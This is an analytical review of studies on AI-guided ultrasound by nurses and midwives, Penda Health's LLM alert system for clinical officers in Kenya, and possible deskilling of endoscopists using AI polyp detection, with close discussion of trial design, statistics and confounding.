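The first large study appeared in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2021. Narang and colleagues gave eight nurses an hour's teaching and nine practice scans, and the nurses then scanned 240 patients with software from Caption Health. Five experts judged the images, with sonographers' scans for comparison. According to Wright and colleagues' summary, at least 90% of the nurses' scans were good enough to assess each feature of the heart that the experts looked at, and 92.5% were good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle.

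Trost and colleagues repeated the design with HeartFocus at two teaching hospitals, in Bordeaux and New York. Eight nurses who had never used ultrasound had half a day's training, practised on up to nine patients and then scanned 30 patients each. An experienced sonographer or cardiologist also scanned every patient, without AI. Five cardiologists judged the scans without knowing who had taken them. They found all 240 of the nurses' scans, and all of the experts' scans, good enough to assess the size and pumping function of the left ventricle, the size of the right ventricle and any significant fluid around the heart.

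That result comes from a fairly lenient test, because an examination passes if any of its ten views shows the feature well enough. The nurses did worse on single views. For the large vein that returns blood to the heart, 77.5% of their clips were of diagnostic quality, compared with 98.3% of the experts'. The nurses took 24 minutes per scan on average. DESKi, the company that makes HeartFocus, funded the trial, and four of its employees co-wrote the paper.

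The main lung study is a 2025 trial by Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*. At four sites, 176 patients with shortness of breath had one scan from a health worker with AI and another from a lung ultrasound expert without it. Five expert readers, who did not know who had taken the scans, judged 98.3% of the AI-guided scans to be of diagnostic quality. This differed from the result for the experts' scans by 1.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

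The "nonexperts" included four doctors who already had experience with lung ultrasound, and they took 38 of the 176 scans. Of the 21 people who scanned with AI, 12 were nurses, who took 82 scans. Including the experienced doctors can have made little difference to the success rate, because only three scans fell short. Even if none of those three was theirs, the other staff succeeded in 135 of 138 scans (97.8%). Those without a medical degree had a 30-minute talk and two and a half hours of supervised practice.

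Results were much weaker outside hospitals. Wright and colleagues gave ten novices in rural and remote Australia (six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers) online lessons and two half-days of training on Caption Health's software. The novices scanned 181 patients, and a senior sonographer scored the images. Views from beside the breastbone were of diagnostic quality in 72% of patients, and views from the tip of the heart in 55%. Only 81 patients (45%) had adequate scans from both positions. Doctors took 110 of the 181 scans, so the results reflect doctors' scanning more than nurses'.

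Several things could explain the gap. Wright and colleagues scored single views, which is a harder test than asking whether a whole examination is usable. Their novices had no cardiology department nearby to learn from. No expert scanned the same patients, so some of the poor images may come from patients who are hard to scan. Image quality was worse in larger people. Training matters too. In a 2024 study that Wright and colleagues cite, 42 staff on a neurology intensive care unit used guidance software after a ten-minute introduction, and only about half of their images of one basic heart view were interpretable.

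Wright and colleagues conclude that guided scanning suits occasional use when no sonographer is available, and is not yet good enough for routine task shifting. They would use it to rule out disease in patients whose scans look normal and send the others for a full examination. That only works if novices' images are good enough to show that a heart is normal, and in their study the images often weren't.

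### Dating a pregnancy without reading the image

Midwives and novices can date a pregnancy with much less scanning skill than a heart scan takes. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by finding and measuring particular parts of the fetus. In a blind sweep, the user draws the probe across the abdomen without looking for anything, and software estimates the age of the pregnancy from the video. Radiology Business' *AI boosts performance of novice nurses when assessing pregnant patients via ultrasound* describes an early study in which nurse midwives took the sweeps.

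The same research group, led by the obstetrician Jeffrey Stringer at the University of North Carolina (UNC), then compared novices with experts in 400 women in Zambia and North Carolina. The novices had one day's training, according to UNC's *AI enabled device revolutionizes pregnancy care* (2024). Expert sonographers measured the fetus on high-end machines. The researchers compared the AI's estimates from the novices' scans and the experts' estimates with a reference age for each pregnancy, so nobody had to judge the novices' images. Between 14 and 27 weeks, the AI was off by 3.2 days on average and the experts by 3.0, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-powered ultrasound tool aids novices in obstetric imaging*. The AI's estimate was within a week of the reference in 90.7% of assessments, compared with 92.5% for the experts.

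Evidence from the places that most need the method is still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, a review from August 2026, cites a meta-analysis in which only one of 17 studies came from a low- or middle-income country. A study of 969 women at 13 health facilities in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa should add to this evidence. Under its protocol, *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, trained midwives date pregnancies with AI, and the study compares their results with sonographers' measurements. The purpose is to screen women for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. This screening is reliable only if the date is right.

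### Which part of the work moved

A scan involves taking an image, interpreting it and acting on the result. The table shows who took and interpreted the images in these studies, and who decided whether they were good enough.

| Scan | Who takes the image | Who decides it is good enough | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heart scan | Sonographer or cardiologist | The same person | Cardiologist |
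| Heart scan with AI guidance | Nurse | Mostly the software | Cardiologist |
| Lung scan with AI guidance | Nurse, medical assistant or other staff | Mostly the software | Expert reader, after the software has marked signs of fluid |
| Pregnancy dating by blind sweep | Midwife or other novice | Not the midwife's task | Software |

In the heart and lung studies, nurses took over only the taking of images. Trost and colleagues state that interpretation remains a cardiologist's responsibility. The trials also did not test what nurses would do with a result. Scanning adds one task to nurses' scope of practice but leaves their clinical autonomy about the same. Clinical officers in Kenya who receive AI alerts are in a different position, because they already diagnose and treat patients themselves.

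Pregnancy dating is almost the reverse, because the midwife learns very little about ultrasound but gets an answer without waiting for a sonographer. Midwives already make decisions that depend on how far along a pregnancy is, and a reliable date gives them better information for those decisions. A clinician can therefore gain authority from a tool that teaches little skill, which neither the hopeful account nor the deskilling account quite allows for.

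The hopeful view of AI-guided heart and lung scans is that nurses in places without sonographers can now offer a test that their patients would otherwise travel for or go without. The gloomier view is that the nurses are just following an oval on a screen, and the lung trial gives this some support. Of its 21 operators, the one who did the most scans, 19, was a phlebotomist, whose usual job is drawing blood. A pharmacy technician did seven. If people with so little clinical training can do the task, it needs few of the skills that a nursing licence certifies, and a manager who has moved it from sonographers to nurses could move it again to cheaper staff. Autor and Thompson's model implies that sonographers' pay is most at risk.

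A health service can benefit when the skill is in the software. Wright and colleagues note that programmes that train nurses and community health workers to screen for rheumatic heart disease lose expertise when those staff move elsewhere. With AI guidance, a newcomer could replace them sooner. But a nurse who leaves takes little scanning skill to a clinic without the software, unless following the prompts also teaches people to scan.

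### Scanning with the guidance off

Two of the heart studies looked at whether novices improve with practice, though only with the software on. Trost and colleagues found high quality from the first ten scans onward, which left little room to improve. Wright and colleagues first found that scans from a user's eleventh onward had nearly three times the odds of being complete. Most of that difference could reflect who was scanning, since a few people, mainly doctors, did most of the later scans. When they allowed for differences between individual users, the effect of practice disappeared (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.48 to 1.06). They treat this second analysis as exploratory because experience and profession overlapped so much. They still conclude that users improve, which their data don't really show.

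Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing unassisted performance, though they studied residents, not nurses. At Stanford, they randomly assigned 38 internal medicine residents with no formal ultrasound training to carry a portable scanner for two weeks, either with or without Ultrasight's guidance. All then scanned the same healthy volunteer on another manufacturer's machine, so that the test would measure skill rather than familiarity with one device. This machine appears to have had no AI guidance, though the paper does not say so explicitly.

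| Result | Learned with guidance | Learned without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for five heart views, before | 239 seconds | 264 seconds |
| Median time, after two weeks | 151 seconds | 267 seconds |
| Median image quality (out of 25), before | 13 | 11 |
| Median image quality, after two weeks | 15 | 11 |

The residents who had learned with guidance became much faster, and the others did not improve at all. The evidence on quality is weaker, because half of the final four-point gap was there at the start, though the two groups' scores did not differ significantly then. The residents had used their scanners only about five times each, so guidance may teach skills as well as help during the scan, at least for a while. But five of the 38 residents dropped out before the final test, and the test used one volunteer whose heart was easy to see, so the results are weak evidence about patients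 who are hard to scan. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to tell whether users keep the skill or come to depend on the software.

Residents may also learn more from the prompts than nurses would, because they know more cardiac anatomy and expect to interpret scans one day. A nurse whose part ends when the software records the clip has less reason to understand the image.

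Nurses can learn to scan without prompts if the task is small enough. In *Implementing focused echocardiography and AI-supported analysis in a population-based survey in Lesotho*, 16 nurses and nursing assistants with no experience of heart scans had two days of hands-on training in taking a single view with a cheap handheld device. The study describes using AI only to read the finished images, with a cardiologist checking the results. Of 754 uploaded scans, 660 (87.5%) were usable. That is a higher share than the Australian novices achieved with guidance, though the patients and the definition of a usable image were different. Trost and colleagues had no group of nurses scanning without AI, so they can't say how much of their result came from the software and how much from half a day's teaching.

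### What the echocardiography society and nursing authors want

Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) set out the British Society of Echocardiography's position on AI in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, published in July. The group included cardiologists and cardiac physiologists, the profession that does many of Britain's heart scans. They accept that AI guidance helps novices take usable images and could speed up diagnosis where experts are scarce.

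The worries differ for experts and novices. Experts may lose skill or stop questioning the software, especially if they aren't required to stay involved in the analysis. Novices may gain "unwarranted confidence" from tools that make a difficult task feel easy. A person without basic training may also not recognise a poor view, a false image or a serious abnormality, and the software may hide the problem by producing something that looks like a proper scan.

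In Trost and colleagues' study, 99.7% of the clips that HeartFocus recorded automatically were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% of those that nurses recorded by hand. Nurses mostly recorded by hand when the software had failed to find a good view, so these were harder cases, and the nurses may have known that the clips were poor. Still, when novices need to judge an image without the software's help, it is likely to be for the patients whose images are hardest to judge.

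Bennett and colleagues recommend training in data literacy, quality assurance and the interpretation of AI output, and want health professionals to keep the final decision. Patients they consulted asked that staff stay as competent as before, in case the AI is wrong or unavailable. This does not establish how much scanning a nurse should be able to do alone before using guidance, and the position statement would be more useful if it set a minimum standard.

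Many British centres already have automated measurement built into their machines and still book 45 to 60 minutes for each scan. Bennett and colleagues found little evidence from the National Health Service that AI lets clinicians see more patients, and warn that poor images can make AI measurement slower.

Nursing authors are more interested in what nurses could take on. Garry Brydges, a nurse anaesthetist at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, lists automated ultrasound among the technologies that require a new definition of nursing's scope of practice (in *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*). In Britain, Morris and Westwood, in *Could AI support expansion of nurse roles?*, cite a Cochrane review of 82 studies with more than 28,000 patients, which found that nurses can safely deliver much of the hospital care that doctors traditionally provide. The review is good evidence for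 task shifting in general, but it doesn't show that a few hours with guidance software are enough to prepare a nurse to perform a scan.

### Rules and pay

Regulatory approval of the software is separate from the question of who may use it. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared Ultrasight. Most AI devices of this kind reach the American market by a route that, as Bennett and colleagues explain, requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require prospective clinical evidence. Clearance lets a company sell a guidance program but does not license the program to practise, as some proposals for medical AI would.

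How insurers and health systems should pay for AI-guided scans was still unsettled in 2025, when Trost and colleagues called for economic studies to inform reimbursement. Bennett and colleagues find no consensus on who is liable when AI contributes to a harmful diagnosis. With guided scans, those who might be liable include the nurse who held the probe, the company whose software accepted the image and the cardiologist who read it.

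## AI error alerts for clinical officers in Kenya

Kenya's clinical officers already diagnose and treat patients themselves, after a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and a one-year supervised internship. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for the mostly rich OECD countries, so clinical officers often have no senior colleague to consult. An AI tool gives them little new authority, but it can change how good their decisions are and how freely they make them.

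Most of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a private social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. In 2019, Penda added simple decision trees for some common conditions to its electronic record. Within a year, alongside other quality work, staff adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. Officers still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and treating, because the fixed rules covered only a small part of what they saw each day.

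### From a button to a traffic light

Penda's LLM tool, AI Consult, first appeared in February 2024 as a button in the patient record. Officers could click it, choose a type of feedback and read the model's comments on the visit so far. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. At first, some staff feared the tool would replace them. Many officers skipped it when they felt sure of a case, so it couldn't help when they were confident but wrong. Penda designed the longest type of feedback partly to teach, but officers chose it in only 15% of uses, compared with 61% for a short summary.

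A panel of Kenyan doctors then checked what officers did with the advice in 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). In 62% of visits, the officer changed nothing after reading the model's comments. Officers acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. Both percentages may partly reflect how seldom officers change what they have already written, so the gap may be weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. When the researchers reviewed the harmful advice they had classed as major, they found that in most cases the model had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's note. An officer "followed" that advice by leaving the plan alone.

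*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025 and which runs without a click. Whenever an officer finishes typing and leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the system sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

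| Colour | Meaning | What appears on screen | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell | Open it or ignore it |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it, then change the plan or keep it |

In one case, an officer prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. A red alert warned that the record showed no infection to justify the drug, and the officer removed it.

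Much of the design work went into deciding when to interrupt officers. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because an examination without them is incomplete. Penda was more lenient about gaps in patient history, since early testing produced so many red alerts that officers would have had to drastically change how they wrote notes.

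An alert can prompt an officer to use a skill instead of replacing it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri listened, recognised a whoosh from training and referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

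### The 2025 study

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits handled by 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, and asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 of these visits. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, from March onward, officers with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without them.

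The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without alerts and 49% of visits with them. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement score was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and supplied several co-authors.

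About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated by officers with alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. Visits with alerts took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

The alerts did little at first. In February, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda also tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check on some part of the visit was still red. Early on, this share was 35–40% in both groups (the software also checked visits by officers without alerts, but didn't show them the results).

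Penda's managers then appointed respected colleagues to coach officers every week, praised those who used the tool well, and sent each officer with alerts a personal left-in-red rate and a ranking by tenths among colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the group with alerts and stayed at 40% in the other group. Penda had also fixed slow response times, which may explain part of the drop. One prediction that follows from McKinlay and Stoeckle's argument is that managers will use software's records to compare clinicians. Penda's managers did something close to this in order to reduce errors.

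### Learning medicine or learning to write notes

Korom and colleagues also argue that officers became better clinicians, citing the share of visits in which the first check on any part came back red. This share fell from 45% to 35% during the study among officers with alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. The first check on a diagnosis comes before any advice about that diagnosis, so it seems to reflect what an officer does unprompted.

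This performance is not fully unassisted, because an early alert about the history can lead to a better diagnosis later in the same visit. Korom and colleagues reply that first checks on the history improved as well. But officers with the tool also knew a check was coming, so they may have taken more care than they would have with the software off.

Officers may instead have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts. The model uses only the written record, so an officer can avoid a red alert either by giving better care or by writing more down. By the end of the study, officers with alerts wrote a median of about 600 characters a note, against 490 for the others. Their largest improvement was in history-taking (32% fewer errors), where ratings depend heavily on what the officer wrote.

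Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. The models found 22% and 19% fewer treatment errors in the group with alerts, and the physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The officers had spent weeks writing for a language model before language models rated their visits.

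Better note-writing probably isn't the whole explanation. The share of visits in which the first treatment check was red fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. A longer note can make an unnecessary antibiotic look better justified, but it doesn't take the drug off the prescription. Note-writing is also part of care, because an officer who has to record how often a child has had diarrhoea has to ask the mother.

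Separating the two explanations requires examining the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. The health workers there had about three years of training, according to *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025), a presentation by the same team. They drafted a care plan for each patient, got feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinic saw the same patients and compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

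Abaluck and colleagues found that the feedback led health workers to change their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read the notes rated the assisted plans more highly, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. With the LLM's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more anaemia and urinary infection tests that did. They did not detect significantly more disease.

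This result weakens the Kenyan one but doesn't refute it. Penda's raters also worked only from records, but Penda had spent months adapting its tool to local guidelines and coaching officers to use it, while the Nigerian team deliberately tested an LLM "out of the box". The fall from 45% to 35% is reasonable evidence that Penda's officers learned something, but it can't show how much of what they learned was medicine. The reductions in errors probably overstate the improvement in care.

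### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a trial of whether the tool helped patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing which officers had the tool.

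Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 patients (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a difference in either direction.

The adjusted ratio can favour the tool even when the raw rates do not, because the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 8.6% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. If patients at some clinics are more likely to return unwell whoever treats them, the group with more of those patients starts at a disadvantage. The table gives a hypothetical example with two clinics.

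| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 10 of 200 (5%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 800 (1.25%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, yet the AI group has more failures overall because half of its patients come from clinic A. Agweyu and colleagues used a model that gives each clinic and each officer its own underlying failure rate, then estimates the tool's effect on top of those rates.

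The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is based on only 196 treatment failures, spread among 103 officers. Michigan Public reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, and a reader could easily miss that the AI group had eight more failures than the control group. Estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics.

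Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which few tools could achieve. Their results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may barely change their outcomes.

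The officers with the tool did write better records. The same family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as great with the tool. Treatment of specific conditions hardly changed. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% for officers without it. They did not diagnose more high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. These groups were fairly small, but the pattern resembles the one in Nigeria, where the notes improved more than the care. Spending on antibiotics, which does not depend on anyone's rating of a note, fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the LLM cost 4 cents.

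### When officers disagreed with a red alert

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions to be unjustified. The breakdown below is based on the trial's diagram of these decisions.

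| What the officer did with the advice | Alerts | Decisions the panel judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel therefore objected to most departures from the advice, including partial ones, though some may have been sensible. One alert in the 2025 study, about a toddler with anaemia, advised the officer to reconsider the diagnosis, look for the cause, consider iron tests and add anaemia to the treatment plan. An officer who did everything except order the tests would presumably count as partly following the advice. The panel also worked from records, which may not include an officer's reasons. One officer in that study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything.

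Such reasons probably don't account for most of the 716 unjustified decisions. If the panel was broadly right, patients missed out on good advice because officers were free to refuse it. Making the advice binding would also put patients at risk, because about one red alert in 24 contained advice that the panel considered somewhat unsafe or worse. By the end of the 2025 study, the tenth of officers who responded most to the alerts left no visits in red. Penda counted this as success, but the colours would be the same for an officer who agrees with every alert and one who has stopped arguing.

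AI Consult leaves clinical decisions to the officer, and the trial suggests that officers use that autonomy. It does less to protect their control over the terms of their work. During the 2025 study, managers could see each record, each alert's colour and what the officer did next, and they used this information to rank officers. Hospitals that require nurses to answer a warning within minutes control them more directly, but ranking individual officers also makes it harder for them to reject an alert. The trial added no incentives or enforcement, which may be one reason officers followed so few alerts in full. This may also help explain why visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, whereas alerts had added three minutes in the 2025 study.

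The officers who have spoken publicly seem to like the arrangement. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and compares it to "having a superior". One clinician interviewed by Obong’o and colleagues said the tool saved walking from room to room to consult a colleague. That is quicker, but those conversations also let officers learn from one another.

### A trial with the alerts switched off

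Unlike the Polish colonoscopy study, neither Penda study measured how clinicians performed without the tool after a period of using it. Obong'o and colleagues note that the effects of withdrawing such tools are understudied, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance could erode clinicians' skills.

Penda may already hold some of the data. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, at almost the same clinics. If the trial assigned officers afresh, some who had worked with alerts for 11 weeks lost them that week. Agweyu and colleagues don't report results for these officers separately. Comparing them with control officers who had never had the automatic alerts would give a rough idea of what officers retain after the alerts are removed.

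A trial designed to test whether the alerts build or erode skill could use the silent mode. Penda would first run the software silently for every officer for a month, to measure how they work without alerts. It would then turn on the alerts for a random half of the officers at each clinic, which would keep the mix of patients similar, and turn them off after a year. If the officers who had worked with alerts made fewer errors than the others over the next two months, after adjusting for each group's errors in the first month, that would mean upskilling, while more errors would mean deskilling. No difference would mean that the alerts had helped only while they were on.

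The colours could not be the main measure, since officers may have learned to write for the software. Physicians at the clinics would have to examine a random sample of the officers' patients, as they did in Nigeria, without knowing which officers had worked with alerts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in treatment errors of about seven percentage points, as in the 2025 study, they would need to see roughly 1,200 patients from each group, if results cluster by officer as much as Agweyu and colleagues assumed. Seeing about 2,400 patients would take a lot of physicians' time, but a trial of patient outcomes would need 139,000 people.

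Switching off the alerts could put patients at risk. In the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who did not have the tool, and the software had silently logged several red alerts about the case. During the withdrawal period, a supervisor would have to watch the silent alerts and step in when one indicated a life-threatening problem. The trial would still count that visit as an error. Most of Penda's current officers have had access to some version of AI Consult since 2024, so new recruits straight from their internship would make a cleaner comparison. Testing them would also show whether officers who start out with alerts ever learn to manage without them.

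## Colonoscopy with and without AI polyp detection

Researchers in Poland, Japan and Norway have run tests close to the one that Penda has yet to run. They recorded how often doctors found growths in the bowel during colonoscopies with the AI off, after the same doctors had used it for months or years. The Polish doctors found growths less often than before they used AI, but the Japanese and Norwegian doctors did not.

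In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (usually a gastroenterologist, sometimes a surgeon) passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling it back. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

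This measure is more reliable than most in research on medical AI because a laboratory confirms each adenoma, whereas the physicians who rated Penda's visits had only the officers' notes. But it varies with the patients examined. In the Polish study, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones.

### What the software marks

Endoscopists miss 20 to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to an August 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Polyp detection software uses a neural network trained on large sets of labelled colonoscopy images and videos. It analyses the live picture and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some products also make a sound. The endoscopist decides whether the spot is a polyp and removes it if necessary. Researchers have counted 26 or 27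 false alarms per colonoscopy in some studies, though most last only a moment.

The software can mark only what the camera shows. Current products don't warn an endoscopist who withdraws the scope too fast or leaves part of the lining hidden. The software helps spot polyps, but the endoscopist alone still steers the scope and exposes the lining.

In randomised trials, the software works well. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it, a ratio of 1.21. Results in ordinary practice have been less consistent. At Zhou's unit at Stanford, the detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it.

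### Four Polish centres before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report the Polish study in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced polyp detection software from Olympus between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a larger trial. From then on, the software switched on and off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors performed colonoscopies with AI on some days and without it on others.

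The study compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with unassisted colonoscopies from the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

| Period and method | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
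|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, unassisted | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

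Detection fell at all four centres. The two that started highest, at 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points, and the counts for the other two imply falls of about 4 points and 1 point. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls may be regression to the mean. That could explain why some centres fell more than others, but not why the average of all four fell, unless detection at all four was unusually high by chance during the autumn baseline period.

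The fall was also concentrated in a few doctors. The detection rate of the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their old rates, the 19 endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients after AI arrived, roughly 26 of them patients of the five women. There is no obvious reason why software would affect women's skills more than men's, so the difference more likely comes from something about a few individuals or their centres. In that case, the result depends on fewer doctors than the total of 19 suggests.

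The more dangerous findings did not decline. Endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but the missing adenomas seem to have been mostly less advanced.

### Why detection was low even with the AI on

The 25.3% in the last row of the table is hard to explain, because if the endoscopists had kept their old skill and the software had helped them as much as in the trials, they would have found adenomas in about 34.4% of patients (28.4% × 1.21). They did no better with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, and possibly worse. The difference from the old rate could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02), but the shortfall from 34.4% is far too large for that.

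A decline in unassisted skill alone can't explain this result, because performance with the AI on would then be roughly the same as in the trials. So either the patients had fewer adenomas to find, or whatever lowered performance with the AI off also lowered it with the AI on.

There is good reason to suspect that a change in patients contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the four centres take more people from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy, and these procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. People from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. To explain the whole fall, the 587 extra patients would have needed a detection rate of about 14%, half the old average and about the same as for patients under 60. But the median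 age fell only from 62 to 59, and the share of men, who have more adenomas, rose. A change in patients could therefore fairly easily explain part of the fall, but only a large change could explain all of it. The centres had not recorded why 37% of the patients came, which limits any adjustment for the reason.

If only the patients had changed, the expected rate with the AI on would be about 27% (22.4% × the trials' ratio of 1.21). The observed rate was 25.3%, and chance could explain the difference.

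In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the near-doubling of procedures tired the doctors. This is less convincing than it looks, because the count leaves out screening colonoscopies, which stopped just as the others increased, so total workload may hardly have changed. Osmani's stronger objection is that three months is a very short time for doctors with 27 years' experience to lose a skill. The 734 procedures with AI come to about 39 per endoscopist, and each had already done more than 2,000.

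A change in attention could happen that fast. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when polyp detection was on. If this habit carries over to days without AI, unassisted detection falls. If the endoscopist also exposes the lining less carefully, detection falls on AI days too, because less of the lining appears on the screen for the software to analyse. That would fit all three rows of the table.

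The same rows could also reflect a change in patients. The regression model behind the odds ratio of 0.69 compares the months before AI with the months after it, so its estimate of AI's effect includes the effect of anything else that changed that December and was not in the model. The study also does not include withdrawal times, which would have shown whether endoscopists had started to hurry. A comparison group of centres that never got the software would have settled most of these questions, since the suspension of screening would have affected them as well.

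### The letters and the authors' reply

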